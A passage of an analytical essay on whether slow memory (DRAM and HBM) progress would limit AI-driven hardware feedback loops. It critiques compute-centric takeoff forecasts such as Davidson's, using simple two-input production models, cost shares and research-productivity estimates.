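A hard limit would also make r a poor guide to the future. Under the equation, steadily growing research can keep density growing steadily, however slowly. But if capacitors can't get closer together than some minimum distance, more research on the same cell eventually stops raising density, and its r falls towards zero. The average r since 2016 would then be too high for the next generations of flat DRAM. It would also be of little use for predicting progress in 3D DRAM, where makers could add layers without moving the capacitors closer together.

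If this explanation is right, each DRAM generation will raise density by about a fifth or less until makers redesign the cell, even with much larger budgets. Several such generations in the early 2030s, after years of higher research spending, would be strong evidence for it. A jump in density from 3D DRAM would be harder to interpret, because the extra spending might have paid for the redesign that overcame the old limit. The best test would compare progress in flat DRAM before and after the boom, if makers keep developing it for long enough.

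## What slow memory progress does to hardware feedback

If memory research achieves less than logic research, AI that does both will improve logic faster than memory, and whole systems may improve only as fast as memory does. This is the third sense in which memory could be the binding constraint. The best-known forecasts of hardware feedback can't settle whether this would happen, because they measure hardware by how much arithmetic it can do. A simple model with two inputs suggests that slow memory progress reduces the growth of whole systems by roughly a third to a half. The reduction would be larger if AI sped up chip design much more than memory research.

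### How forecasts count hardware

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would need to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. The result depends on how fast developers can enlarge their biggest training run, and Davidson measures its size as

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

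A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and "software" is how efficiently training algorithms use each one. Hardware research raises the middle term, with an r of about 5. AI does a growing share of that research as training runs get larger.

The formula has no term for memory. A chip that does twice as much arithmetic per dollar counts as twice as good, even if it spends half its time waiting for data. Slow memory doesn't lower the figure, though expensive memory does, because the price of a GPU includes the memory in its package.

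Davidson does allow for one kind of bottleneck, in which machines and equipment perform a fixed share of the research tasks and neither people nor AI can replace them. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI researchers with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. That limit applies to hardware as a whole, so it can't represent memory falling behind logic.

In later work at the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues describe the chip technology loop as producing chips with more arithmetic "and other improved specs", which could include memory. But in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) start from the same r of about 5 for FLOP per dollar. They cut it to about 3 by assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, then double it to 6 because better chips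 also allow more capable models. They lower it to 4 because the easy improvements run out, and somewhat further because some experts think current technology is near its limits. They still expect r to be comfortably above 1, and put the chance that this loop accelerates by itself at about 65%.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) measures how much chips can still improve in operations per joule. It estimates that today's chips perform about 10 trillion operations per joule and could improve another 200-fold within current technology. The 200-fold estimate rests on *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, in which Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu find room for a 50- to 1,000-fold gain in processors.

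Fetching data uses energy too. At 10 trillion operations a joule, one operation takes 0.1 picojoules, while moving one byte out of HBM takes about 16. A program that does 600 operations per byte therefore uses a total of about 0.127 picojoules per operation. If arithmetic became 200 times as efficient and memory didn't change, the total would fall to 0.027, so overall efficiency would improve less than fivefold. When decoding for a single user, at 2 operations per byte, the improvement would be about 1%.

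### A model with logic and memory

To see how much the missing term matters, suppose that a system's performance P depends on its logic L and its memory M:

P = [a × L^p + (1 − a) × M^p]^(1/p)

L and M both start at 1, and a is the weight on logic. The number p sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), which measures how easily extra logic can make up for scarce memory. At an elasticity of zero, the system needs logic and memory in fixed proportion, so P is the smaller of L and M. At an elasticity of one, the formula becomes L^a × M^(1−a).

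Suppose a designer spends the same amount on each input every year, and the money buys 15% more logic and 7% more memory each year than the last. After ten years, L is 4.05 and M is 1.97. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.3, p is −2.33. Raising L and M to that power gives 0.038 and 0.206, which average 0.122. Raising the average to the power of 1/p gives 2.46. Memory now accounts for 84% of the sum inside the brackets, because the negative power makes the scarcer input count for more.

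| Case | Elasticity | P after ten years | Average growth | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution | 0 | 2.0 | 7.0% a year | 7.0% |
| Low substitution | 0.3 | 2.5 | 9.4% a year | 8.2% |
| Elasticity one | 1 | 2.8 | 10.9% a year | 10.9% |

If memory had kept up with logic, P would have reached 4.05 in every case. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, memory's influence keeps rising, and after twenty years the low-substitution system grows by only 7.3% a year. At exactly one, memory slows growth by a constant amount but never determines the growth rate alone. Above one, the growth rate eventually depends on logic alone.

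But even with no substitution, designers could stop splitting their budget equally and buy fewer logic chips and more memory chips. The cost of a system with the original performance would then fall to 0.5/4.05 + 0.5/1.97, or 38% of what it was, so a dollar would buy 2.6 times as much. Shifting the budget recovers most of the difference between the first and last rows. The recovery doesn't last, because memory's share of spending rises from 50% to 67% in ten years, and growth slows towards 7% as that share approaches 100%.

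The growth rates matter at least as much as the elasticity. Logic and DRAM density have both grown by about 10% a year recently. If density were the right measure, the elasticity would make no difference. But if we use arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth instead, logic improved faster than memory until 2022.

### How substitutable memory is

The elasticity of 0.3 comes from research on the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a set of tasks that all have to get done. When the elasticity is below one, total output stays finite even with unlimited output of every task but one, because the scarcest task, which they call a weak link, limits the total. They base their value of 0.3 on studies of how well machines replace workers, most of which find elasticities of 0.3 to 0.7.

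They also argue that if cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, the share of income going to computers should grow as they get cheaper and more plentiful. In American business, that share instead fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) makes the same point with transistors. A desktop computer gives each person 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times as productive.

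None of this measures the elasticity of substitution between logic and memory, and the same test on accelerators gives an ambiguous result. With no substitution and the growth rates above, spending on memory relative to logic should rise by about 7.5% a year. Component shares suggest that it rose by around 16% a year between early 2024 and late 2025. The increase is consistent with an elasticity below one, but it was too fast to be explained by slow technical progress alone.

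### The cost-share rule

Those shares also show roughly how much a cheaper component would help. If the design doesn't change, the total cost falls by

component's share of the cost × fall in the component's cost

Epoch AI estimated that logic made up 13% of component spending in late 2025 and memory 63%. A 30% fall in the cost of logic would lower the total by about 4%, and the same fall in memory by about 19%. The same budget would buy only 15% more accelerators if logic were free, but 2.7 times as many if memory were.

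The shares can also serve as weights in the two-input model. If we leave out packaging and other parts, logic gets 17% and memory 83%. The three cases then give 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 after ten years, so overall progress stays close to memory's pace whatever the elasticity.

That result overstates memory's importance if part of its share is scarcity profit. Micron's gross margin across all its products was about 57% in late 2025, so manufacturing made up 43% of its prices. If the same held for HBM, and Micron lowered its price only by the amount it saved, a 30% cut in manufacturing cost would lower the price by 13% and the cost of an accelerator's components by 8%. In a shortage, the price might not fall unless the improvement also let factories make more bits. Logic prices include TSMC's profit, so the 4% is also too high.

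A 30% fall in the cost of memory would lower its share of total component cost to 54%. Components are only part of the cost of running AI, which also includes the chip designer's profit, the rest of the server and electricity.

### Why AI may speed up memory research less

Most of the 5,000-fold growth in arithmetic on Nvidia's chips came from shorter numbers and new instructions, which engineers can test in simulation. DRAM density depends much more on etching deeper holes, coating them evenly and finding better insulators. Simulation can narrow the options, but engineers still have to make the wafers and measure them.

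Davidson and colleagues recognise that some kinds of hardware research are slower than others. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks. Better machines from ASML take longer because they have to be built and installed, and basic materials science can take longer still. They argue that the slowest work won't set the pace, because it contributes little to progress and, as AI improves, it will shorten the delays.

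The first of these arguments is reasonable for logic but weak for DRAM density, where materials and processes account for much of the progress. The strength of the second depends on what causes the delay. AI could plan better experiments and reduce the number that fail, but a wafer would still need time to pass through hundreds of steps. HBM bandwidth is an intermediate case, since it depends on circuit design as well as on vias and packaging.

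Some memory improvements, such as 3D DRAM and wafer bonding, also need new plants or machines, so they belong partly to the slower feedback loop of making more chips.

A small calculation shows how much the waiting matters. Suppose that physical tests take up 20% of the time in chip design and 60% in memory research, and that AI does everything else ten times as fast. With w as the share of time spent on tests, the overall speed-up is

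1 / [w + (1 − w)/10]

This gives a 3.6-fold speedup for chip design and a 1.6-fold speedup for memory research. The two shares are invented, and real projects can run tests in parallel, but a faster AI would widen the gap. If thinking took no time, chip design would speed up fivefold and memory research 1.7-fold.

The documented uses of AI fit this pattern so far, though they are weak evidence. Google's AlphaChip arranges circuits on a logic chip. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a ten-year plan whose many contributors include Hoshik Kim of the memory maker SK hynix, calls for AI to help at every stage of hardware design, including writing design code, checking it and turning it into circuits. It also calls for AI models that obey the laws of physics, for work ranging from discovering materials to designing chips, and these could help with a memory cell. But the plan sets goals,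 so it can't show how much faster memory research has become.

Memory makers' product plans are a more direct measure, and they don't show faster progress yet. Micron expects only the usual gain in density from its next generation, though engineers must have done much of the work on it before AI could help a great deal.

### If AI speeds up the two unequally

If the speed-ups of 3.6 and 1.6 carried over fully to yearly progress, logic would improve by 65% a year instead of 15%, and memory by 11% instead of 7%. Over ten years, logic would improve 147-fold and memory 2.9-fold. The table shows the effect on the whole system, with equal starting weights.

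| Elasticity | P with equal spending on each | P if money shifts to memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |

This is the best argument that memory could cap the loop. At today's rates, a designer who can shift money gets 2.6 to 2.8 times the performance, whatever the elasticity. With the unequal speed-up, the range is 5.6 to 21 times. The 5.6-fold gain is for a system with no substitution, and an AI that made logic research even faster would add almost nothing to it, because memory already makes up 98% of the cost. If memory research had also sped up 3.6-fold, that system would have improved 21-fold too.

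The calculation ignores diminishing returns, which would slow both inputs over ten years. It also holds software fixed, and AI has the shortest delays in software.

### Ways round slow memory

Software can make up for slow memory progress by moving less data. Smaller KV caches and speculative decoding have measurably done this, and AI could look for more such methods without waiting for a factory. If better software halved the data needed per token every five years, it would add 15% a year to memory's growth. Memory would then effectively grow by 23% a year instead of 7%, compared with 15% for logic. Some software improvements also reduce arithmetic, so the gap between memory and logic narrows only to the extent that software reduces data movement more than arithmetic.

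System design helps in the same way. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* describes how Nvidia uses arithmetic and bandwidth better by splitting prefill from decode, without changing the peak speed of either. Epoch AI expects scarcity to make AI companies work harder on efficient serving. Chen and colleagues want a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency within ten years, partly by stacking memory and logic. DRAM density will only roughly double in that time, so nearly all of that gain would have to come from such substitutes.

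These substitutes can't make up for slow memory progress indefinitely. A designer can split prefill from decode only once, and a model that stores less about each earlier token eventually gets worse. Substitutes have worked well for a decade, so an elasticity of zero is implausible over similar periods, but it is much harder to say how much they could help if logic improved 147-fold.

Research can also shift to whichever input is scarce. The three large memory makers account for about a tenth of the world's spending on chip research, so moving a ninth of the rest to memory would double their effort. Memory's growth would then rise from 7% a year to between 9% and 14%, depending on how much the added researchers duplicated one another's work. Human specialists can't easily change fields, but a company can give the same AI model a different problem the next day. Test wafers and laboratory machines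 would be harder to move, though memory makers can now afford more of them.

A new DRAM cell could matter more than either. If stacking helped DRAM as it helped flash, and density grew by 21% a year, memory would improve 6.7-fold in a decade and logic would become the slower-improving input. AI might make this happen sooner by helping to find a cell that makers can stack cheaply, but the gain would still arrive only as fast as the new equipment.

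### Whether the loop still accelerates

Hardware feedback accelerates by itself only if r is above 1. For DRAM density, r has been between about 0.9 and 1.8 since 2016. The adjustments that Davidson and colleagues make for chips would multiply this by 0.6 for the share of thinking, by 2 for more capable models and by two thirds for harder progress. That gives 0.7 to 1.4, compared with 4 for FLOP per dollar after the same adjustments. A feedback loop limited by growth in DRAM density might therefore accelerate or fade out, while one measured in FLOP per dollar looks safely above the threshold.

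At first the loop would do better than that, because logic still has some weight. With the cost shares as weights, r for the whole system would be 0.17 × 4 plus 0.83 times the figure for memory, or 1.3 to 1.9. If the elasticity is below one, logic's weight shrinks as logic gets cheaper, and r gradually falls towards the figure for memory alone.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations show a similar pattern for the whole economy, in which weak links delay acceleration but don't prevent it. If automation continues as it has since 1950, yearly growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but only around 2060, after machines take over the last tasks that depend on people. By analogy, automating chip design would not be enough if people still had to run the experiments on memory cells.

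Better software could keep AI progress accelerating even if better chips didn't. Davidson and colleagues add the r of each loop together, and they use an estimate of 1.2 for software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Adding 0.7 for a memory-limited chip loop gives 1.9, well above 1. They put the chance of acceleration at about 50% with the software loop alone and about 75% with software and chip technology together. If slow memory cancelled the whole contribution of better chips, their estimate would therefore fall by about 25 percentage points, before counting any gain from building more factories.
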